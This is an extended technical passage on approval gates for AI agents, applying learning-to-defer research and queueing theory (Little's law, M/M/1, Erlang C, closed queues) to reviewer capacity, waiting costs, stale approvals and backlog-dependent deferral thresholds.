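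In all these tests, the system found out how well the model would have done, even when it had consulted a person. A company would have less information, because damage from an unreviewed action may stay hidden for weeks. Saketos and colleagues assume the opposite, that the system learns whether its own answer was right only when it defers and an expert has finished the review. This is closer to how an approval gate works, and it increases the downside of saving reviews, because the system doesn't find out whether it was right when it skips one.

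### Separate caps for each reviewer

When reviewers have different skills, the gate also has to decide who gets each request. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built an early method for this, DeCCaF, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They point out that if one expert were better than all the others, ordinary learning to defer would send that person every case, regardless of their workload.

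DeCCaF first trains a classifier to estimate how likely an automatic decision is to be right. A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. This model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn from records in which only one person judged each case. Most organisations have records of this kind. Earlier methods for several experts assumed that every expert had judged every case. Both models give more weight in training to cases where an error would be more serious.

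The last step assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work. Let pᵢₐ be the estimated probability that decision-maker a gets case i right. A constraint-programming solver (software that searches for the best solution that meets a set of conditions) looks for the assignment with the highest total pᵢₐ in which each case goes to exactly one decision-maker and each expert receives exactly, or at most, the number of cases set for that batch. Proving that a solution is the best can take a very long time, but Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds.

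DeCCaF was tested on a public set of synthetic bank-account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, which were divided among a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst was a formula whose chance of error varied with the details of the application. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three settings for how heavily a false alarm counted relative to a missed fraud. Each scenario was run with 25 variations in training data and workload caps.

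The main competing method assigned each case to the expert with the highest estimated chance of being right, or to the next best if that expert had no capacity left. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the middle cost ratio, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 3.40 for DeCCaF, 3.63 for this method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone, in units of one missed fraud. DeCCaF was significantly better than the competing method in five scenarios and about equal in the sixth, where it also did not clearly beat random assignment. Alves and colleagues put the average reduction in misclassification cost at 8.4%, which roughly matches the gap between DeCCaF and the competing method.

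It isn't clear how much of the 8.4% comes from respecting caps well, because DeCCaF differs from the method it was compared with in both how it models the experts and how it assigns cases. The experiment also gave the classifier about the same number of alerts as each analyst, so people handled nine alerts in ten. That is a good test of matching cases to people, but in the running example people see only 15% of actions, and choosing that 15% is the harder problem. Finally, DeCCaF assigns cases only after the whole batch has arrived, so an agent's request would have to wait for the batch to close. That delay is fine for overnight work but a poor fit for a coding agent in the middle of a task.

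### Why the cap should be set at the time of use

Other methods limit deferrals by adding a constant cost for each expert to the training objective. Alves and colleagues object that experts work in shifts and take days off, so a cost that suits Monday's team may be wrong for Tuesday's. In the running example, if one person's absence cuts the cap from 12 reviews an hour to six, the right threshold rises from $19 to about $26, but a gate trained with a cost of $19 keeps sending 12. If the agents spend a day on safer work and the mean value of review falls to $5, the same gate sends fewer than two requests an hour, although the reviewer has time for 12. The right threshold that day would be about $9.50. The number of agents also changes the right threshold, for reasons that a later section covers.

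DeCCaF takes the caps as an input when it assigns cases, so it doesn't need retraining when the rota changes. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the classifier get worse at the cases that usually go to experts, and it has to decide those cases itself when the experts are away.

A deferral penalty that the system adjusts during use avoids both the penalty fixed in training and the wait for a batch. Wu and colleagues do this with a counter for each decision-maker, which they call a virtual queue, although no request waits in it. If the reviewer's share is 15%, every deferral adds 0.85 to the reviewer's counter and every action that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.15, down to a minimum of zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the reviewer's expected accuracy before comparing it with the model's.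 A reviewer who has had too many cases is therefore less likely to be chosen until the share is back on target. A larger multiple keeps the share closer to its target but weakens the guarantee on accuracy. The method controls only the long-run share, so it can still send a reviewer 20 requests in a busy hour, and the company has to change the share itself when staffing changes.

Other recent papers address related problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps learning while experts join and leave the pool. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes lower and upper workload limits in training and models people's accuracy as changing with their workload. The budget in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the system consults experts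 during training, not how many cases they review afterwards.

### A hard cap on questions from language-model agents

The experiments above used classifiers or simple algorithms. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested agents built from eight language models on customer-service tasks where the agents could ask a simulated user for more information. The agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session without a cap. Zhang and colleagues set hard caps of between one and three questions, after which the agent had to carry on without asking any more.

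One score for the burden on the user counts each question and adds a penalty if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. A language model assigned the penalties. People compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and when they picked one as taking more effort, their choice matched the score 75% of the time.

| Method | Task reward (0–100) | Burden on the user (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
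| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Fixed threshold on the estimated value of a question | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Hard cap of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Hard cap plus a check of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The fixed threshold, a version of the fixed-cost rule, didn't reduce the burden, while the cap halved it and lowered reward by about five points. A higher threshold might have reduced the burden, but someone would have had to find it, whereas a cap works even when the estimates of value are poor.

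The language model also rated the questions higher under the cap, with an average value of 69.4 out of 100 compared with 63.5 without a limit. But a cap limits only the number of questions, and the agent still has to choose which ones to ask. In the last row, the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and dropped any it could answer from the record or look up, which raised the average value to 71.7. Zhang and colleagues found that the same check without the record lowered both the reward and the judged value of the questions at equal cost, so the agent needed the record for the check to help.

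These caps applied only to optional questions. Confirmations that the customer-service rules required were exempt, and approval requests are more like those confirmations than like optional questions. An agent that runs out of approvals may delete a production table, which is a more serious mistake than the wrong size of shirt it may buy if it runs out of optional questions. The results are a good reason to cap clarifying questions, but they provide little evidence about how many approvals an organisation can safely do without.

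## How waiting time grows with the number of requests

Under the cap of 12 reviews an hour, the reviewer has 24 minutes of each hour to spare. If requests came exactly five minutes apart and every review took exactly three minutes, no request would wait. But agents send requests at irregular times and some reviews run long, so a request often arrives while the reviewer is busy with another.

A reviewer can't prepare for a busy spell by working ahead in a quiet one, because there is nothing to read yet. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, builds this into its formula for the reading that remains at the end of each period:

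reading left at the end = max(0, reading left at the start + new reading − time available)

If new requests need 30 minutes of reading in the first hour and 90 in the second, the total equals the reviewer's two hours, but 30 minutes of reading still remain at the end. The backlog in the formula cannot fall below zero, so the reviewer's 30 unused minutes in the first hour do not carry over to the second.

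### Little's law

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog with the response time. If a requests arrive per hour on average and their mean response time is T hours, the mean backlog N is

N = aT

The law follows from calculating the total time that all requests spend undecided over a long period in two ways. The total is the number of requests times the mean response time if we add it up by request, and the length of the period times the mean backlog if we add it up by minute. Equating the two and dividing by the length of the period gives the law. According to the textbook chapter *Delay Models in Data Networks*, it holds for almost every queue that reaches a steady state, regardless of the order of service.

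The law also gives the holding cost. At the $3 threshold, multiplying the arrival rate by the mean response time gives an average backlog of 2.9 requests. Holding each request costs $60 an hour, which gives the first section's total of about $170 an hour.

Applied only to the request under review, the law gives the utilisation, ρ = a × s, where s is the mean service time in hours. Twelve requests an hour at 0.05 hours each give a utilisation of 60%.

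### One reviewer and random arrivals

Predicting response time from the number of requests requires assumptions about how irregular arrivals and review times are. The simplest model, called M/M/1 in queueing theory, has one reviewer, exponentially distributed review times, and requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).

A new request then finds N others on average. Each of them needs another s of the reviewer's time, even the one already under review, because with an exponential distribution a review that has lasted ten minutes has as much time left on average as one that has just begun. The new request needs s as well, so T = s + Ns. Replacing N with aT gives

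T = s / (1 − ρ)

With three-minute reviews, the formula gives these results:

| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Mean response time | One in ten takes longer than | Mean backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 69 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 138 minutes | 19 |

Going from 18 requests an hour to 19 adds only three minutes of reading but doubles the response time. At 20 an hour the formula gives no finite response time, because the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

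Longer reviews increase response time even more than extra requests do, because they raise both utilisation and the time spent reading each request. At 10 requests an hour, lengthening each review from 3 minutes to 4.5 triples the mean response time, from 6 minutes to 18. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, active review time rose by slightly more than 50%.

Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, found a similar curve in a simulated software team with eight developers and two code reviewers. As the share of AI-generated code rose, the mean wait before review went from 0.11 hours at 37% utilisation to 0.79 at 62%, 2.72 at 81% and 10.74 at 94%. When AI generated all the code, utilisation reached about 100% and the mean wait was 72 hours. Part of the increase comes from the simulation's assumption that AI-generated changes are larger and take longer to review. The delays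 come from simulating each change's passage through the queue, not from field data or a waiting-time formula.

### Reviews of uneven length

Real service times needn't follow an exponential distribution. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s, keeps the random arrivals and the single reviewer but allows any distribution of service times. It measures their unevenness by the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. This is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 for an exponential distribution. The mean wait before service, W, is

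W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this formula to model human review of AI output and describes the three factors as congestion, variability and mean service time. At 80% utilisation with three-minute reviews, the reviewer does the same amount of work whatever the value of c², but W is 6 minutes if c² is 0, 12 minutes if it is 1 and 30 minutes if it is 4.

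A simple mixture of short and long reviews can produce a c² of 4. Suppose that nine requests in ten take one minute to review and the tenth, perhaps a long migration script, takes 21. The mean is still three minutes. At 16 requests an hour, the reviewer spends 56% of the time on the long reviews, so more than half of new requests arrive during one, with an average of 10.5 minutes of it left.

The same reasoning gives the formula. A new request waits for the rest of the current review, which averages R minutes (counting zero if the reviewer is free), and then for the requests ahead of it. By Little's law, there are aW of those on average, and reviewing them takes aWs, or ρW, minutes. So W = R + ρW, and therefore W = R/(1 − ρ). In the example, R is 6 minutes and W is 6/0.2, or 30 minutes. R depends on the square of the review time, because a review that lasts twice as long is twice as likely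 to be under way when a request arrives and has, on average, twice as long left.

A high c² requires a few reviews that are far longer than the rest, so moderate differences in length aren't enough. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulates auditors who need five units of time to review a failure and one to review a success. With its average success rate of 60%, c² is only about 0.57, compared with 1 for an exponential distribution.

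This also makes c² hard to measure. A team that timed 20 reviews from the mixture of one-minute and 21-minute reviews would have a 12% chance of recording no long ones, in which case it would conclude that review times don't vary. Bartolucci and Vivo call the variability of AI-assisted work the hardest quantity in their model to estimate for the same reason. In their model, the long tasks come from AI errors that get past review and return as rework.

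In theory, the mean wait can be infinite even at a utilisation below 100%, if a small fraction of reviews are long enough. A reviewer who stops working through the queue until a colleague answers a question about one request makes that review longer than necessary, and delays every request behind it. Setting that request aside and reading the next one avoids this delay.

### Requests that arrive in bursts

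Kingman's approximation, published in 1961, extends the formula to arrivals that are more or less regular than a Poisson process:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × s

Here cₛ² is the squared coefficient of variation of service times, and cₐ² is the same measure for the gaps between requests. For Poisson arrivals, cₐ² is 1 and the formula reduces to Pollaczek–Khinchine. If cₐ² is 4 and service times are exponential, the mean wait at 80% utilisation is 30 minutes, the same as for the uneven reviews above.

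Bartolucci and Vivo expect arrivals in real workflows to be bursty because of deadlines, shift changes and product releases. Agents add other causes. A developer might start ten agents on similar tasks at once, and because they share a model and instructions, they are likely to reach their first risky step at about the same time. A shared fault can also synchronise agents that started hours apart. If the password to a test database expires, every agent that needs it fails within minutes, and several may ask for permission to reset it. Ten requests that reach an idle reviewer together wait 13.5 minutes on average, and the last waits 27 minutes.

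Grouped arrivals lengthen waits more when the reviewer is already busy. If 16 requests an hour come in groups of four at random moments, the first request in a group waits 30 minutes on average. The average over all four is 34.5 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for requests that arrive one at a time. These figures are exact for exponential service times, because the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula still applies if each group counts as one long request.

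Kingman's formula gives 48 minutes for the same case. It assumes that the length of one gap is unrelated to that of the next, but here three gaps of zero always follow a long one. Alenezi also found that simulated waits were 16–33% shorter than those given by a related approximation for several reviewers. One likely reason is that each developer in the simulation finishes one change before starting another, so the arrivals aren't independent. Kingman's formula becomes exact as utilisation approaches 100% if the gaps are independent. For an organisation whose agents share schedules and faults, it gives only a rough guide, and replaying the organisation's own log of request times through a simple simulation would work better.

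### Several reviewers and one queue

With several reviewers, a request waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the probability of this for Poisson arrivals and exponential service times. For m reviewers with utilisation ρ, let

B = (mρ)ᵐ / (m! × (1 − ρ))

The probability of waiting is then

C = B / (1 + mρ + (mρ)²/2! + … + (mρ)ᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)! + B)

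and the mean response time is

T = s + C × s / (m(1 − ρ))

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses this model for decisions that an AI system passes to human experts. The arrival rate is the number of decisions multiplied by the share that the system declines to make. An approval gate's arrival rate can be calculated the same way. In the running example, four agents submit 80 actions an hour. With a deferral threshold of about $9.20, 40% of them, or 32 an hour, go to reviewers.

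Suppose the company has two reviewers for these 32 requests. If each has a separate queue that receives 16 requests an hour, the mean response time is 15 minutes. Pooling, which means letting any free reviewer take the next request from one common queue, reduces it to 8.3 minutes with the same workload and no new hires. About a quarter of the time, separate queues leave one reviewer idle while a request waits for the other, and pooling prevents this.

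Larger pools do better still at the same utilisation of 80%:

| Reviewers in the pool | Requests an hour | Requests that have to wait | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 32 | 71% | 8.3 minutes |
| 4 | 64 | 60% | 5.2 minutes |
| 8 | 128 | 46% | 3.9 minutes |

These figures assume that every reviewer can judge every request equally fast, whereas Chen and Stratton's reviewers mostly handled code they already knew. For two reviewers handling 32 requests an hour between them, the benefit of pooling disappears if unfamiliar requests lengthen the average review from 3 to 3.3 minutes. A company near capacity should therefore pool only reviewers who know the same systems, even if that means keeping payments and database changes in separate queues.

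Bartolucci and Vivo simplify by treating a whole team as one fast reviewer. This is fairly accurate under heavy load. For two people receiving 32 requests an hour, it gives 7.5 minutes instead of 8.3. It is inaccurate under light load, because two people can't finish a single request in half the time one person would take. At four requests an hour, it gives 1.7 minutes, when the true figure is just over three. Bartolucci and Vivo also advise measuring the capacity of the scarce reviewers, such as senior staff, rather than that of the whole organisation. For an approval gate, that means counting only the people allowed to approve the action in question.

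### Nights, other duties and changing loads

All of these formulas assume that reviewers are always on duty. Suppose that one agent works around the clock with a threshold of $16, which produces about four requests an hour, and that the only reviewer works from nine to five. The day's 96 requests take 4.8 of the reviewer's eight hours. At this utilisation of 60%, the M/M/1 formula gives a response time of 7.5 minutes. But 64 requests are already waiting when the reviewer starts at nine, and the reviewer doesn't catch up until one in the afternoon. The average wait across all requests is about six hours and 40 minutes.

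Weekends are worse, because 256 requests build up between Friday evening and Monday morning. The reviewer works through them faster than new ones arrive during the day, but the backlog grows again each night and doesn't reach zero until the end of Wednesday, even though the week's requests take only 84% of the reviewer's 40 hours. Reading faster would help little with a request submitted on Friday evening, which waits 64 hours before anyone is there to open it.

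Reviewers with other duties cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer who gets 12 requests an hour turns to other work whenever the queue is empty and doesn't check it again for half an hour. Only 40% of requests arrive during these half-hours, but they pile up and delay later ones. The mean response time for all requests rises from 7.5 minutes to 22.5, although the reviewer has enough time to handle every request. Checking the queue every ten minutes instead would reduce the mean to 12.5 minutes.

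The formulas also describe long-run averages, which a busy queue takes a long time to reach. A standard estimate of how long a single-reviewer queue takes to settle is s/(1 − √ρ)². With three-minute reviews, this is four and a half hours at 80% utilisation and 78 hours at 95%. If a reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue and receives 19 requests an hour, the day will usually end before the average response time gets near 60 minutes, so the formula overestimates the delay.

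A short overload is also manageable, even though the formulas give no finite answer for it. The daily cap of 96 reviews in the previous section allowed 30 requests to arrive in one hour. The reviewer decides 20 of them, and the last to arrive waits about half an hour. If requests then fall back to 12 an hour, the extra ten take 75 minutes to clear. More generally, *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if new reading never exceeds the time available by more than a fixed amount over any stretch of consecutive periods, the unread work never grows by more than that amount. If new reading exceeds the time available on long-run average, the backlog grows without limit, at least while agents keep sending requests as they wait.

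The load can also change with the number of active agents, which matters most for small groups. *Delay Models in Data Networks* shows that assuming a constant arrival rate is reasonable when requests come from many small sources, but not when they come from a few. If agents start at random and an average of 100 are active, the number typically varies by about 10%. With an average of four, it varies by about 50%. Four agents that each send four requests an hour use 80% of one reviewer's time, and the M/M/1 formula gives a response time of 15 minutes. But when the average is four, five or more agents are active 37% of the time, and requests then arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can decide them. If agents' tasks last for hours, a large backlog builds up during these periods, and the average response time will be well above 15 minutes.

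## What an agent waiting for approval costs

In the running example, an undecided request costs $1 a minute, however long it has been waiting. This flat rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but it combines several costs that behave differently as the wait gets longer.

| Part of the cost | How it changes with the length of the wait |
|---|---|
| Late results | Grows steadily, then jumps if the task misses a deadline |
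| Resources and locks | Grows steadily, then jumps when other work has to stop for lack of them |
| Saving and restoring the agent's state | About the same for a short pause as for a long one |
| Changes in the situation | The risk grows with time, and a change can force a new review or make the approved action harmful |

### Late results

People's time is often the largest part of the cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares the fees for running AI agents with the cost of users' waiting time, which makes up about 58–98% of the total. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort level cost $1.24 per task in fees and $4.62 with the user's time included. Users who do something else in the meantime lose less. These figures cover waiting for an agent to finish its work, not for a reviewer, but a stall at an approval gate lengthens the same wait.

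This cost grows in proportion to time until the task misses a deadline. Suppose the clean-up script has to run within 30 minutes, or else a mailing goes out to the duplicate records at a cost of $100. With one reviewer and the M/M/1 model from the previous section, the costs per request are:

| Utilisation | Mean response time | Cost at $1 a minute | Chance of missing the deadline | Expected cost of missing it |
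|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | $6 | 0.7% | $0.67 |
| 80% | 15 minutes | $15 | 14% | $14 |
| 90% | 30 minutes | $30 | 37% | $37 |

From the first row to the last, the steady cost rises fivefold and the deadline cost rises 55-fold. A company whose tasks have deadlines will therefore underestimate the cost of a busy reviewer if it multiplies the average wait by a flat rate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) lets the holding cost rise faster than the number of tasks in the queue to account for missed service agreements and lost customers.

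Saketos and colleagues assume that each request costs a flat rate per minute of waiting. Even then, the total cost of clearing a backlog grows roughly with the square of its size, because each extra request waits for all those ahead of it. If each review takes three minutes and each unfinished request costs $1 a minute, clearing 10 requests costs $3 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or $165, and clearing 20 costs $630.

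### Blocking and saved pauses

The computing resources a waiting agent uses depend on how the software pauses it. Apache Airflow, an open-source system for scheduling data-processing jobs, offers a blocking review step, which keeps the agent's process running while it waits. The process checks for an answer about every ten seconds until the reviewer decides or the wait times out, and throughout that time it occupies one of a limited number of worker slots for running jobs. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, the agent's message history and tool results exist only inside that process, so blocking avoids having to save and restore them.

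An occupied slot does little harm until other jobs need it. One reviewer at 90% utilisation has an average backlog of nine requests, which leaves nine blocked agents holding slots. A company with ten slots would often have none free for other jobs, even though the agents in them are idle.

A saved pause avoids this by writing the agent's progress to storage, as LangGraph and OpenAI's tools do. On Cloudflare's platform, a saved workflow can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* also describes how code written by a model resumes after approval. The platform reruns the code from the start, fills in the results of completed calls from a log, executes the approved call and continues. Resuming takes about as much work after a month as after a minute. But the code still uses what it read before the pause, which may be out of date.

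Blocking is reasonable when reviewers answer within minutes, and simpler to build. If a request may wait overnight, saving the state is much cheaper.

Some resources remain unavailable even when no process is running. In the system that *Right to History* (2026) describes, an action awaiting approval keeps the budget reserved for it, so the agent can't use that budget for anything else. If the reviewer rejects the action, the agent still loses a fifth of the reservation.

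A lock on a database record does more harm because it stops everyone else from changing the record. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' writes on a PostgreSQL database where other writers gave up after waiting a quarter of a second for a lock. An agent that kept its lock while waiting 15 minutes for a response would hold it 3,600 times as long as those writers would wait. Agents should therefore release their locks before they ask for approval, but the data can then change while they wait.

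### Approvals that go out of date

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a payment that a reviewer correctly approves shortly before the company blocks the vendor. By the time the agent uses the approval, the payment should no longer be made. The clean-up script could have the same problem if another team attaches new orders to some of the duplicate records while it waits for approval.

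The risk depends on how often something relevant changes. If this happens once every five hours on average, at random times, the chance of a change is 5% in 15 minutes, 18% in an hour and 96% in the 16 hours from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. A reviewer who looks at the current data will catch many of these changes, but one who sees only what the agent recorded at submission will not.

The agent may also change the script after the review. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by storing a fingerprint of the exact item the reviewer approved. A separate component holds the credentials for the action and blocks it if the fingerprint, the company's policy or the agent's route to the action fails a check. Any later edit voids the approval and may require a new review. But none of these checks compares the database with what the reviewer saw, so an unchanged script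 would still run on changed data.

Zheng and colleagues tested two ways to close that gap. A version check refuses the action if the record has changed since the agent read it. A condition check refuses only if the facts that made the action safe no longer hold. When harmless changes happened just before the write, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. Neither check let through an unsafe write of a kind the conditions covered. But the condition check missed all five hazards outside its conditions, so someone has to think of the right conditions in advance. Zheng and colleagues timed the changes deliberately, so their figures don't show how often approvals go out of date in practice.

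Unnecessary blocks also add to the queue. If a version check voids one approval in five and each voided request needs a new review, 16 requests an hour require 16/0.8, or 20, reviews an hour. That takes all of one reviewer's time, and the longer waits give the data more time to change.

### How stalls add up over a task

A task that needs four hours of work and ten approvals takes 6.5 hours if the agent waits 15 minutes for each response. If it waits 30 minutes, the task takes nine hours and no longer fits into a working day. A single reviewer's response time rises from 15 to 30 minutes when requests increase from 16 to 18 an hour, so two more requests an hour from elsewhere in the company can delay this task by 2.5 hours.

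In the running example, an agent needs about ten approvals in four hours of work when the deferral threshold is $21. The ten reviews avoid about $310 in losses. Waiting for them costs $150 if each response takes 15 minutes and $300 if each takes 30, so the longer delay cancels almost all of the benefit. At a $3 threshold, the same work would require 59 approvals. Even at 15 minutes each, the agent would spend almost 15 hours waiting to do four hours of work.

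A task that needs many approvals is also likely to include at least one unusually long wait. At a mean response time of 15 minutes, one response in ten takes more than 35 minutes. If a task needs ten approvals and the response times are independent, the chance that at least one takes this long is 65%.

### When waiting agents send no new requests

The formulas in the previous section suit agents that do other work while they wait. A fixed group of agents that instead stop at each deferral forms a closed queue, in which each agent alternates between working and waiting. The backlog can't exceed the number of agents, but adding more agents eventually stops increasing the amount of work they finish.

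At a threshold of about $22, an agent in the running example defers one gated action in nine, or one for every 27 minutes of work. If a three-minute review follows at once, the whole cycle takes 30 minutes and each agent sends two requests an hour. The reviewer can decide 20 an hour, so the number of agents that would fill the reviewer's time is

(27 + 3)/3 = 27/3 + 1 = 10

The textbook chapter *Bounds on Performance* derives this saturation point for closed queues in general. Output can grow at most in proportion to the number of agents up to that point, beyond which the reviewer's speed sets the limit.

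Ten agents would fill the reviewer's time exactly only if their requests never overlapped. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives an exact solution for machines that break down at random and share one repairer, which also fits agents that share one reviewer. With N agents and exponentially distributed review times, the share of time in which the reviewer has nothing to do is

p = (9ᴺ/N!) / (1 + 9 + 9²/2! + … + 9ᴺ/N!)

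where 9 is the ratio of 27 minutes of work to three minutes of review. The average number of agents at work is 9 × (1 − p), which gives these results:

| Agents | At work on average | Reviews an hour | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 9 minutes |
| 15 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 19 minutes |
| 20 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 33 minutes |
| 30 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 63 minutes |

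Going from 10 agents to 20 adds only 1.5 working agents, and going from 20 to 30 adds almost none. With 20 agents, the backlog settles at about 11, so more than half of the agents are idle at any time. This may still look healthy on a dashboard because the backlog has stopped growing.

Faster agents don't help at this point either. If a new model does the same 27 minutes of work in half the time, the saturation point falls from 10 agents to 5.5, and the reviewer still decides only 20 requests an hour. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that made a similar mistake when it planned to replace its office computers. It expected a model with a much faster disk to improve performance by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But the processor was the bottleneck, and the new model's processor was slightly slower. A similar simple calculation predicted that the new machines would do worse under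 heavy load, and tests confirmed this with about 15 or more terminals.

### Fan-out in research on robots

Researchers who study how people supervise robots use the same formula. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot remains useful without attention (neglect time) and how long the person needs to get it going again (interaction time). One example robot drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits, much as an agent stops at an approval gate.

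Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, wrote the formula as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one, and called the result an upper bound. If three interactions fit into one robot's neglect time, the operator can look after three other robots during that time, for a total of four. For agents that work for 27 minutes between three-minute reviews, the formula again gives 10.

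A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more finished work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention by driving more slowly. Similarly, if an agent takes 57 minutes to do a task that used to take 27, fan-out rises from 10 to 20, but one reviewer still can't approve any more work per hour. They also expected each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember. If this lengthens the review of a 27-minute task from 3 minutes to 4.5, fan-out falls from 10 to 7.

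Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the original formula was too optimistic because it left out waiting. They added waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

To measure the waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. The average wait was 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36–67%, depending on the type of software support. The drop was 36% even in the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, and nobody supervised more or fewer than four drones, so the experiment didn't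 directly test these calculated limits.

The two kinds of waiting affect approval requests differently. If an idle reviewer takes two minutes to notice each request, those minutes are lost and fan-out falls to 27/5 + 1, or 6.4. An alert for each new request could recover most of that loss. But when a request waits because the reviewer is deciding another one, the reviewer's time isn't lost. Adding that wait to the interaction time underestimates how much work one reviewer can support, though it does usefully show that agents will stand idle.

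### When a long wait is still the better choice

Under the fixed-cost rule, at $1 a minute, a $40 review of the clean-up script justifies a response time of up to 40 minutes. If the script has a 2% chance of destroying records that would cost $100,000 to replace, the review is worth $2,000 and justifies a response time of up to about 33 hours. This comparison leaves out the delay to other requests, which the next section adds.

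The flat rate can overstate the cost of a long wait. A wait from Friday at five until Monday at nine comes to $3,840 at that rate, but if the agent's state is saved and nobody needs the clean database before Monday, pausing over the weekend costs almost nothing. The company should still check on Monday that the script fits the current data.

A stalled task also leaves the company with more options than a wrong action does. The company can cancel the task, give it to a person or find a safer method, so the loss is usually no more than the value of the task and the work that depends on it. Deleting the wrong records can do far more damage than the clean-up was worth. A long wait is therefore often the better choice for actions that are hard to undo, even when the risk estimate is rough.

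Waiting for approval can be harmful when the agent is trying to stop damage that is already happening. If a faulty program is corrupting customer records, every minute the agent waits for permission to shut it down adds to the harm. A gate based only on the risk of the shutdown would defer the request, although a wrong shutdown might do less harm than the delay.

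## Deferral thresholds that depend on the backlog

A $40 review of the clean-up script justifies a 40-minute response time only if nobody else needs the reviewer. Otherwise, every request that arrives before the reviewer has caught up waits three minutes longer because of that review. The total added delay is small when the reviewer is idle and larger when requests are already waiting. A gate can account for this by lowering its deferral threshold when the backlog is short and raising it when the backlog is long.

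### What a fixed threshold gets wrong

In the running example with one agent and one reviewer, a fixed threshold of about $8.80 gives the largest net saving (the loss that reviews avoid, minus the holding cost), about $113 an hour. But this threshold is too high when the reviewer is idle and too low when there is a backlog. Even when the reviewer is idle, which is 58% of the time, the gate lets a $7 action run unreviewed. When five requests are undecided, the gate still defers a $10 action, although holding that action until it is reviewed will cost $18.

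A better rule has a separate threshold t(b) for each backlog b, equal to the total cost that one more request would add. In three minutes, one action reaches the gate on average, and a busy reviewer finishes one request. If g is the average net saving per three minutes, the best thresholds satisfy

10e^(−t(0)/10) = g

10e^(−t(b)/10) + t(b − 1) − 3b = g, for b ≥ 1

The exponential term is again the average excess of the next action's value over the threshold. Finishing a request shortens the backlog by one, which is worth t(b − 1), and holding b requests for three minutes costs 3b. Any trial value of g gives a list of thresholds, but they keep rising with the backlog only when g is about $6.02.

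| Backlog | Cost of the new request's own response time | Cost to later requests | Threshold | Actions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | $2.10 | $5.10 | 60% |
| 1 | $6 | $3.30 | $9.30 | 39% |
| 2 | $9 | $4.10 | $13.10 | 27% |
| 3 | $12 | $4.70 | $16.70 | 19% |
| 4 | $15 | $5.00 | $20.00 | 13% |

The cost to later requests includes the reviews lost when a longer backlog raises the threshold. This cost levels off at about $6, because one more request delays the reviewer's return to an empty queue by three minutes, and three minutes of reviewing saves $6 on average. The $40 script therefore justifies a response time of about 34 minutes instead of 40.

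The next table compares net savings per hour at the agent's usual pace and at twice that pace. In both columns, the backlog-dependent thresholds are the ones given above.

| Rule | 20 gated actions an hour | 40 gated actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $3 | $21 | Backlog grows without limit |
| Fixed at $8.80, the best for 20 an hour | $113 | $17 |
| Fixed at $13.40, the best for 40 an hour | $101 | $179 |
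| Backlog-dependent, set for 20 an hour | $120 | $195 |

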